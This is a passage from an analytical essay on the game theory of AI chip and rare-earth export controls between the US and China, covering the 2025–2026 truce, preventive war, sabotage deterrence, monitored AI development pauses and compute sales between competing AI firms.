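Counter-leverage works in the opposite direction by lowering P. If losing Chinese minerals would reduce Washington's payoff under mutual denial from 1 to −3, the threshold when T is 9 would drop from 0.75 back to 0.50. A rival with a strong enough threat can keep a supplier selling even when the supplier would gain a lot by stopping.

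The supplier also has to believe the rival's threat to retaliate. If retaliating would hurt the rival more than putting up with the ban, the rival is in a game of chicken, and the supplier may ignore the warning. The best threat is one the rival can carry out with little harm to itself. Mineral controls may come close, since a shortage of one cheap input can hold up production of a much more valuable product.

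"Never trade again" is also a harsher rule than most governments follow. If retaliation lasts two years and trade then resumes, the threshold at a T of 5 rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. If it lasts only one year, the punishment before discounting only equals the gain from cutting off access, so no weight below 1 is enough to deter a cutoff. A country that always settles disputes quickly will therefore find it harder to deter new ones.

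### Why restraint can fail early

A known end date makes trade much harder to sustain. With T at 9, the side that cuts the other off first gains 6 immediately and loses 2 in each later year that would have had trade. At a weight of 0.95, those losses outweigh the gain only if trade would have lasted at least four more years.

Suppose both sides know that AI will settle the contest after year 10. From year 7 onwards, fewer than four years of future trade are left to protect, so each side cuts the other off. But if both expect trade to stop after year 6, the same is true from year 3 onwards, so they cut each other off then instead. That leaves only years 1 and 2, which are too few for trade to start at all.

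Governments probably don't reason this far back, and nobody knows the date. If the game might always continue for another year, the threshold rule applies and trade can last. Uncertainty does less to sustain trade if both sides expect the danger to grow. With T at 9, trade would survive a constant 10% yearly chance of settlement. But if both sides expect the chance to jump to 30% in two years, they also expect trade to stop then. The little trade that remains isn't worth protecting, so they cut each other off now, while the risk is still low.

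Partial cuts can help because they leave both sides with some trade to lose. If Washington bans only the chips that matter most to the contest, T for the remaining trade might be 5 rather than 9. That trade can continue even with a 30% yearly chance of settlement, although unrestricted trade could not.

Restraint is also easier when a cut-off takes effect slowly and retaliation comes fast. If the victim can respond within three months, the side that moved first has an advantage for only one quarter. Even with a 30% yearly chance of settlement, the weight on the next quarter is about 0.90, well above the 0.75 needed to sustain trade when T is 9. A chip ban works slowly, while mineral controls can stop factories within months, which should make Washington more cautious. But a slow ban also has to start years before the decisive date to be useful. A supplier that believes the date is near may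 accept the retaliation because a later ban would come too late.

### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

China had already retaliated by restricting mineral exports before it imposed its best-known controls. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's widening chip restrictions, The Straits Times reports. On April 4, 2025, it added seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and yttrium, to its export control list, along with magnets containing them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The April controls were a response to President Trump's tariffs rather than to a chip rule. Exporters had to apply for licences before selling to any foreign customer, and Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting halt in shipments froze industries in the United States and Europe.

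In September 2025 the US Commerce Department published the "Affiliates Rule", which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On October 9, China announced much broader controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, they covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A manufacturer outside China could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to export a product containing only a trace of Chinese rare earths.

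Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end its investigations of American semiconductor companies. The United States would lower its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year.

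The White House described the licences as a de facto removal of every control China had imposed since 2023, but the law firm Morrison Foerster called the status of the April controls ambiguous in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* that China's general licensing requirements remained, as did its ban on exports to US military users. China had thus eased its controls while keeping the means to tighten them again.

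The truce held even after China put ten US companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement in June 2026 (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). In September the two governments agreed to extend it to January 10, 2027 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026). Both sides renewed their suspensions in early November.

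### The truce after the November 2026 chip rule

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and tightened shipments to five countries that it linked to smuggling. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) says the US-China truce rested on a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept minerals flowing. By that account, the United States broke the bargain. But US officials complained that Chinese magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than they expected.

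China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but only if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Three days after the rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

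China could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on November 27. Instead, on November 24 it extended the suspension for two months. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University as saying that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

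This is more forgiving than the simple repeated game assumes, for several plausible reasons. The new rule was a partial cut, since Chinese companies could still rent computing power in American data centres, and its effect depended on enforcement. Washington also presented it as closing loopholes in existing controls. Before retaliating, a side has to decide whether a violation has occurred, and an ambiguous rule makes it easier to decide that none has. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. Hours before the extension, Trump had helped to bring back Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, as Nvidia's chief executive, though China had probably planned the extension by then.

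China may also have thought that another round of mineral controls would hurt it too much, which would make the game closer to chicken. We can't tell from a few weeks of restraint whether China was being patient or was reluctant to carry out its threat.

At the start of December, the truce was still due to end on January 10, 2027. Washington had announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and had warned American companies that they could be punished under new Chinese decrees for obeying US law, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches*. The two governments can renew the truce again, so its expiry date doesn't undermine trade the way a final round would. Short renewals also limit what each side risks by trusting the other.

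### Whether China's leverage changed US chip policy

The best evidence is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions risks, reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent publicly said Washington was suspending the rule "in return for" China's suspension of its rare-earth licensing regime. The two suspensions started together, and both governments later extended them to the same day. The Commerce Department gave no substantive reason for its extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but Bessent's statement and the matching dates make an exchange hard to doubt. The rule covers many kinds of technology, though, so its suspension shows that China could change American export controls, but not that it could get more advanced AI chips.

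Fairly good evidence also points to a wider freeze. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had instructions to avoid tough moves on China. The report, relayed in OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*, relied on eight people, including current and former officials. Some officials thought the risk of losing rare earths and magnets had left Washington unable to act. Trump also wanted a meeting with Xi, so he might have avoided new controls for a while even without that risk.

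The case is weaker for chip sales. In the summer of 2025, the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip less powerful than its best. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the rare-earth negotiations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, called the reversal an implicit acknowledgement that China's leverage worked, but partly credited Nvidia's persuasion. Bessent gave another reason, stopping Huawei from setting the technical standard in other countries. Officials who want to sell chips anyway have an incentive to present the decision as a bargain, so Lutnick's statement doesn't settle whether China's leverage caused the reversal.

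Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the stronger H200 is even harder to attribute to minerals. It came soon after the truce, but the White House's list of American commitments doesn't mention AI chips, and the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang.

China's mineral leverage very probably got the Affiliates Rule suspended and probably delayed other controls. It may also have helped bring back chip sales, but nobody can say how much. The leverage didn't prevent the rule of November 2026, which Washington issued while China could still cut off its minerals. That is some evidence that the incentive to withhold compute can survive a serious threat, although the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections had also strengthened calls for tougher measures.

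Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that chip controls shouldn't be up for negotiation, because frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages too important to trade away. If Washington had shared his view of the stakes in 2025, it would have been less willing to exchange an export control for minerals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more practical objection that frequent changes in US policy leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan, when American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment need their cooperation.

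Mutual dependence may also be temporary. Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies*, cites the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci, who compare it to mutually assured destruction and expect several years of "unstable stability". Unlike nuclear deterrence, however, this dependence weakens when one side finds other suppliers. The United States is urging other countries to diversify away from Chinese minerals. If that raised the US payoff under mutual denial from −3 back to 1, the threshold for trade at a T of 9 would return to 0.75.

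### China's limits on buying American chips

China is reducing its dependence partly by refusing chips that Washington is willing to sell. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Beijing could end up approving fewer than 200,000 in total, less than a tenth of the 2 million or more that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

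Officials want companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models), but have allowed limited H200 purchases for training, where Chinese chips are further behind. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies must also keep most of their US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

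Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company hasn't explained why or said whether the halt is permanent.

The limits are in place even though Chinese companies need more computing power. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Beijing is making its developers pay more and wait longer so that domestic chipmakers have customers and a future American ban does less damage.

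This weakens the argument that selling chips keeps a rival dependent. A government that expects a cut-off can refuse to become dependent, and each purchase it blocks reduces Washington's leverage. Permission to buy H200s is also worth little in negotiations, since Beijing has little reason to give up minerals for chips it won't let in. But as long as China's own factories can't match the H200, every chip it leaves in Hong Kong slows its developers just as an American ban would.

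## How a denied rival may turn to force or to an agreement

A country that loses access to chips could stop selling minerals in return, but it could also attack or sabotage the leader's AI projects before the lead becomes decisive, or offer to slow down if the leader does the same. If an attack harmed the supplier far more than refusing to sell had helped it, premise 5 would fail. An agreement to slow down could make refusing to sell unnecessary.

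### Why a rival may not believe the leader's promises

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer a deal that gives each about what it could expect from fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such deals exist under very broad conditions. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the prize. Fighting is worth 40 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

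The deal can still fail if one side will be able to break it later, which is known as the commitment problem. A leader may sincerely promise not to exploit a future advantage, but no court can enforce that promise once the leader has the advantage. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, first strikes and fights over territory that makes its owner stronger. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power leaves one side better off fighting now than accepting what it would get later.

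A chip ban could cause such a shift. Suppose 10 of the prize's 100 comes from this year and 90 from later years. The leader can give the rival at most 10 this year. From next year, the leader needs to offer only what the rival could then get by fighting, which is 80% of 90 times the rival's new chance of winning.

| Rival's chance of winning next year | Most it can expect from peace | Value of fighting now |
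|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.4 | 40 |
| 42% | 40.2 | 40 |
| 30% | 31.6 | 40 |
| 10% | 17.2 | 40 |

Peace is still possible if the supplier keeps selling chips and the rival's chance falls only to 45%. But if a cut-off lowers that chance to 30%, the rival does better by attacking now, even though it would have accepted a lasting promise of 41.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance fell by 8 percentage points a year, the leader could compensate the rival each year and avoid war, even if the chance eventually fell to 10%. A sudden ban is therefore more dangerous than a gradual one, although a gradual one gives the rival more time to prepare.

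The destructiveness of war also matters. If war would destroy at least 80% of the prize, fighting would be worth no more than the 10 available this year, and no decline would justify an attack. A nuclear war would probably destroy that much. But a rival has less destructive options than all-out war, such as a cyber attack on a data centre. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

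### Expectations of future trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that whether two countries will fight depends far more on the trade they expect than on how much they trade today. A country that depends on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but a reason to use force while it is still strong if it expects to lose them.

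For example, suppose imports are worth 10 a year to a country, and losing them after becoming dependent would cost it 20. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, the relationship is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. At 50%, it is worth −5, even if the volume of trade is the same.

Copeland's theory implies that a supplier can create some of the danger before it refuses any orders. If the supplier announces that controls will tighten as AI improves, the buyer will expect to lose access when it matters most. The buyer's expectations also depend on the form of the sale. Placing chips on the buyer's territory partly commits the supplier, because it can't easily take them back. Renting out chips or selling them with a remote off-switch is safer for the supplier, but it gives the buyer no such reassurance and makes it expect worse access in future.

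So far, China has mostly responded to poor expectations of future access to foreign chips by building its own chip industry and limiting its purchases of Nvidia's H200. A country that can replace an import has less reason to fight over it. Japan had no comparable way to replace imported oil in 1941.

### The 1941 oil embargo

Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In 1940, Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in response to Japan's war in China and its expansion into Southeast Asia. When Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on July 26, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan could still legally buy American oil under licence, but American officials wouldn't release the money to pay for it, and shipments had stopped by August.

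Japan had roughly 50 million barrels of oil in storage, enough for perhaps two years of peace or a year and a half of war. In October the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told his colleagues that the navy was using 400 tons an hour, which comes to about 3.5 million tons a year. Japan's leaders had already agreed on September 6 to finish preparing for war by late October unless diplomacy succeeded. They made the final decision to go to war on December 1 and attacked Pearl Harbor six days later, while other forces moved towards the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

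Historians disagree about whether the embargo caused the war or only determined when it began. On July 2, before the freeze, an imperial conference had decided to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conflict to the Japanese army's long pursuit of economic self-sufficiency, which led to conquests that made the country more dependent on American supplies. Because of American shipbuilding, Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, which gave them a motive for preventive war even without an embargo.

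However, accepting a risk of war in July was different from choosing war in December. Many naval leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war, but because it was running out of fuel, they thought further delay was worse than fighting. Copeland treats the case as strong support for his theory. Historians dispute what Roosevelt intended. Jonathan Utley argues that officials below him turned a flexible freeze into a complete embargo, while Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt wanted a firm cut-off, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

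The embargo made waiting far more harmful to Japan, though it probably didn't create the conflict. Even if it only changed the date of the attack, that could have been decisive. The German army was being driven back from Moscow in the week of Pearl Harbor, and Japan's leaders might have been less willing to join a war against the United States once Germany no longer looked likely to win.

A chip ban is less likely to make China as desperate as the oil embargo made Japan. Chips keep working for years, whereas oil is gone once a fleet burns it. Japan could also hope to seize oilfields and pump the oil itself, but an invader could not simply take over an advanced chip factory, which depends on foreign machines, parts and engineers. The two cases would be more alike if China believed that its remaining chips would soon be useless against a decisive American lead.

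### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to such a lead with sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none tries.

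The attacks escalate in stages. A rival starts with espionage, then secretly corrupts training data or model weights so that the finished model performs badly. If this isn't enough, it can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, then threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state couldn't protect a project well enough to escape this threat. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders or strike during construction.

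They argue that this is already the default between the leading AI powers, but that governments need to keep it stable. To do so, they say, states should make clear what would trigger each kind of attack, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services. States should also avoid trying to make their own projects invulnerable, because even a rumour of this could provoke an attack.

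A rival first has to notice the bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a leader that wants to slow diffusion will guard its secrets more closely, which also makes its work harder for a rival to monitor. If CSIS is right that one country could conceal a breakthrough from the other for a year or two, the threatened sabotage might come too late. A government that expects to be unable to see what its rival is doing might also attack a harmless project on suspicion.

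It is also unclear which projects should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. But companies can automate research gradually, and the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night. No event marks the start of a bid for dominance as clearly as a nuclear test marks a new weapon. Inspections might help, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies with the rules, though Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call this idea speculative.

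Escalation is the most serious danger. Bombing a data centre means attacking a nuclear power's territory, so a threat to do it may not be credible, and carrying it out could start the war it was meant to prevent. In the early 1960s, the United States was by far stronger than China and seriously considered crippling its nuclear programme, but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Cyber sabotage is more plausible, though it may only delay a project that keeps copies of its work elsewhere.

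A threat of this kind can also reward whoever attacks first. Fearon shows that peace is stable only if the gain from striking first is smaller than both sides' combined losses from war. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 15% of the prize by fighting, or 30% in total. If a country wins 60% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when its rival does, the gap is 20 percentage points and peace can hold. If AI-assisted cyber attacks change those odds to 75% and 25%, the gap grows to 50 points, and any peaceful division would leave at least one side tempted to attack. Repeated trade can't solve this problem, because a country that loses everything in the first attack can't retaliate later.

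Denying a rival chips probably makes MAIM less stable. A rival without enough chips can't keep up by running its own project, so sabotage becomes one of its few remaining options. It also has fewer data centres to lose if the leader sabotages it in return. A supplier that wants both sides to be vulnerable therefore has a reason to let the rival build data centres it would not want to lose.

### Taiwan

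Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Critics of denying China these chips argue that a ban removes one of Beijing's reasons not to attack the island. Suppose the factories supplied China with 10 units of value a year and the United States with 40. A war that destroyed them would deprive both countries of their supply. After a ban, China would have no supply left to lose, but the United States would still lose its 40 units.

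This matters more as AI becomes more decisive, because destroying or blockading the chip factories would itself be preventive action. China could slow the growth of American computing power without attacking American territory. The effect would be gradual, since existing chips would keep working, but it could stop an American lead of months from growing to several years.

Supporters of denial can reply that China would still lose a great deal in a war. Controls on AI chips leave much of its trade with Taiwan in place, including purchases of ordinary chips, and an invasion would endanger its trade with most rich countries. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, so access to chips was never its main reason for restraint. Weaker AI might also make an invasion harder, especially one that relied on drones and cyber attacks.

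Being denied chips probably has little effect today on Beijing's decision whether to invade Taiwan, because the military losses and economic damage from an invasion would far outweigh the value of the chips. The effect could grow if American officials described TSMC's output as the basis of future dominance while denying it to China. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more AI chips in the United States to reduce the country's exposure to an invasion. That would make Taiwan's factories a less valuable target, but it might also weaken Washington's commitment to defend the island.

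### An agreement that expires

If the leader and its rival both fear a dangerous race, they could agree to pause instead. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would last, because military planners want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Gan asks how much monitoring would overcome that suspicion.

In Gan's game, two countries cooperate by pausing improvements to their AI while continuing safety research. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1. If one country secretly advances and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the country that kept its pause gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

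Monitoring changes the choice by making it possible to catch a cheat in time. If the victim finds out before the cheat has caught up or overtaken it, it restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cooperation is better when

2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring that would miss two thirds of secret advances can therefore be enough to deter them, though a government worried that its rival might act irrationally would want much better monitoring.

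The chance of catching a cheat depends on the intensity of monitoring, *m*, and the time available to respond, *w*. Gan assumes that discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month, so

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

Setting this equal to 0.318 gives mw = 0.383. With 12 months to respond, the countries need an average of 0.032 discoveries a month. With six months, they need twice that rate.

Countries will also accept monitoring only if its burden is no greater than what they gain by cooperating instead of racing. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating and loses 27 × m to monitoring, where m is the number of discoveries a month. They will therefore accept at most 0.056 discoveries a month, which deters cheating only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond.

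The follower's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause and shrinks during it, because both countries keep adding chips while their models don't improve. A secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Better than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
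| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation holds through month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, even though neither country has broken it and the gap between their models is unchanged.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
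| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. By month 31.8, too little time remains for a secret programme to catch up before both sides restart. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips or some other way to extend the agreement.

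Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The result also assumes that briefly overtaking the leader is valuable in itself, for example because it allows a successful cyber attack. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. If only that stage matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that expect each other to race will race.

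If chip denial slows the follower's own research by 25%, its initial catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader longer to respond. But denial may also make the leader more likely to win a race, so the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more from cheating. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the agreement requires a response time of 8.9 months instead of 6.9. In this example, that two-month increase outweighs the 1.5 months gained by slowing the follower.

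### Response lags and trust

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about delay using a game between two firms, and they think the game might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms can develop AI. Once the better AI system gets ahead of safety research, the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises. The firms can therefore race or keep pace with safety research.

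If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is very high, they can keep development in step with safety however long it takes them to see each other's progress. Between these levels, they can do so only if each firm's hidden progress becomes visible soon enough. A firm that cheats builds a lead during the delay, and its rival can't undo that lead by racing afterwards.

A numerical example shows how much the permitted delay can vary. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60% and lowers its rival's at 30%, safety advances half as fast as AI can, and firms discount future profits at 40% a year. Let the yearly rate of disaster be constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits:

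| Yearly rate of disaster | Longest delay that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | None |
| 0.17 | About 7 months |
| 0.20 | About 18 months |
| 0.25 | About 46 months |
| 0.30 or more | No limit |

Greater danger makes restraint easier here because slowing down protects a firm's own profits, but in Gan's game it can also make restraint harder. If a race is almost certain to end in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart the race is not credible. With the much higher risks from Gan's simulations, an agreement becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it is no longer possible from month 10.4.

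Trust matters as well as speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop permanently but may face a rival that never stops. When each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be one that never stops, neither stops, and disaster eventually becomes certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm may wait to see the other stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. A chip ban could reduce trust by convincing the rival that the leader wants to win rather than avoid disaster, but an offer to relax the ban in return for inspections could have the opposite effect.

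### Denial as a way to buy time for safety

Some supporters of chip denial care less about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe. A leader that is only a few months ahead can't slow down for long without losing its lead, so it has little time to make powerful AI safe. If denial slows the rival, the leader can pause for longer and still stay ahead.

Gan simulates this benefit in a scenario where a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lets the leader pause for 13.5 months and lowers the chance to 24%. Halving diffusion allows a pause of 15.2 months and lowers the chance to 18%.

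Nearly all the benefit of slowing the follower comes from the leader pausing for longer. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 28%. A government that denies chips to its rival therefore gets little of the promised safety if it uses the extra lead to develop AI at full speed, which it has commercial and military reasons to do.

The figures also depend on the assumption that danger ends when one country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because it can then prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the follower continues its programme to the end, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's 12-month pause is 94%, since the follower does less safety research. The chance falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's. If it stays half as productive but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety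 progress, the chance falls to 47%. A denial policy that stops the two countries from sharing safety research could therefore do more harm than good.

Opponents of denying rivals access to AI inputs argue that it makes both sides more reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the attitude in a future race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A rival that is denied access has less time for safety and more reason to suspect any proposal to slow down. If the leading side pauses for safety, the rival may see the pause as its only chance to catch up.

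This objection is strongest when the rival expects to remain excluded whatever it does. A leader could instead offer specified quantities of chips in return for inspections, matched safety research and limits on the most dangerous projects. The rival would then risk losing those chips if it cheated, although the leader would have to keep supplying them as the stakes rose.

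## Companies that sell compute and models to their competitors

Governments write the rules on who may buy advanced chips, but companies decide most individual sales, and some of the largest are to competitors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent computing power to Anthropic, whose AI models compete with their own. Their continued sales suggest that high stakes alone don't make suppliers withhold. Developers have refused to supply models to each other several times since 2025, but reversed two of the best-known refusals within months.

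### When refusing a competitor pays

Foreclosure is a supplier's refusal to sell an input to companies that compete with it further down the supply chain. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from making its competitors' inputs more expensive even if they all stay in business. Competitors with higher costs charge more or sell less, so the firm can raise its own price or take some of their customers. It doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

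*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop, adds a second supplier. Two suppliers sell the same input to two manufacturers, until one supplier merges with a manufacturer and stops selling to the other manufacturer. The remaining supplier then raises its price, because the excluded manufacturer depends on it. If the price rises too far, those two will merge too, and the foreclosure will fail. The merged firm therefore does better to keep offering the input at a price just low enough to prevent the second merger. David Reiffen objected in 1992 that the merged firm would then be tempted to undercut the other supplier and win back a profitable sale, so a refusal to sell may not last unless the firm can commit to it.

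A simple calculation shows when refusing pays. Suppose a cloud company earns $20 a month from the compute behind each of a rival's customers, and $50 a month from each customer of its own AI product. If it refuses to supply the rival, the rival loses a share *r* of its customers, and a share *d* of those move to the cloud company. The cloud company can also rent the freed capacity to someone else for a profit of *x*. Refusing pays if

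r × d × 50 > 20 − x

| Situation | r | d | x | Gain from refusing | Profit given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival can rent elsewhere | 10% | 40% | $0 | $2 | $20 | Sell |
| Rival has no other supplier | 100% | 40% | $0 | $20 | $20 | Either |
| Same, and its customers have few alternatives | 100% | 70% | $0 | $35 | $20 | Refuse |
| Rival can rent elsewhere, but another buyer is waiting | 10% | 40% | $19 | $2 | $1 | Refuse |

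In a shortage, refusing to sell to a competitor costs a company almost nothing because other buyers will take the supply, so even a small competitive gain can justify refusing. Strategic decisiveness makes that gain larger. If winning a customer today also improves the company's chance of dominating the market later, that customer is worth more than the profit it brings this month.

A company can earn more by renting its chips to a rival than by using them itself if the rival makes better use of them, for example because its product is more popular. If the company also owns shares in the rival, harming the rival lowers the value of those shares.

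### When a developer needs its own chips

A developer may also stop selling compute without wanting to harm a competitor. If AI does more of its research, having more chips is like having more researchers, so the developer may want to keep the chips for itself.

Suppose a developer uses 1 million chips for research and could rent out another 100,000 for $2 billion a year after costs. Keeping them would give its researchers 10% more compute. Let *e* be the percentage by which research speeds up when compute rises by 1%, so 10% more compute multiplies the speed of research by 1.1^e. If each month of progress is worth $3 billion, whether the developer should keep the extra chips or rent them out depends on *e*.

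| e | Extra progress per year | Value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 months | $1.0 billion | Rent out |
| 0.6 | 0.71 months | $2.1 billion | Keep |
| 0.9 | 1.07 months | $3.2 billion | Keep |

*e* is low while people do most of the research, because they can't make full use of extra chips. It rises as AI takes over their work. But the rent would rise too, because other developers would want more chips for the same reason. A bank or retailer would probably lose access first, while a rival developer with better researchers could still outbid the owner.

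Anthropic seems to have passed up profitable sales to do more research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least two thirds went to training, research and internal use. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, and Anthropic says demand exceeded the compute it had.

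In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. That fits a growing incentive to restrict access, but Anthropic would need a lot of compute to train larger models even if people did all the research. Anthropic's spending on serving customers also more than doubled, so they weren't losing out in absolute terms.

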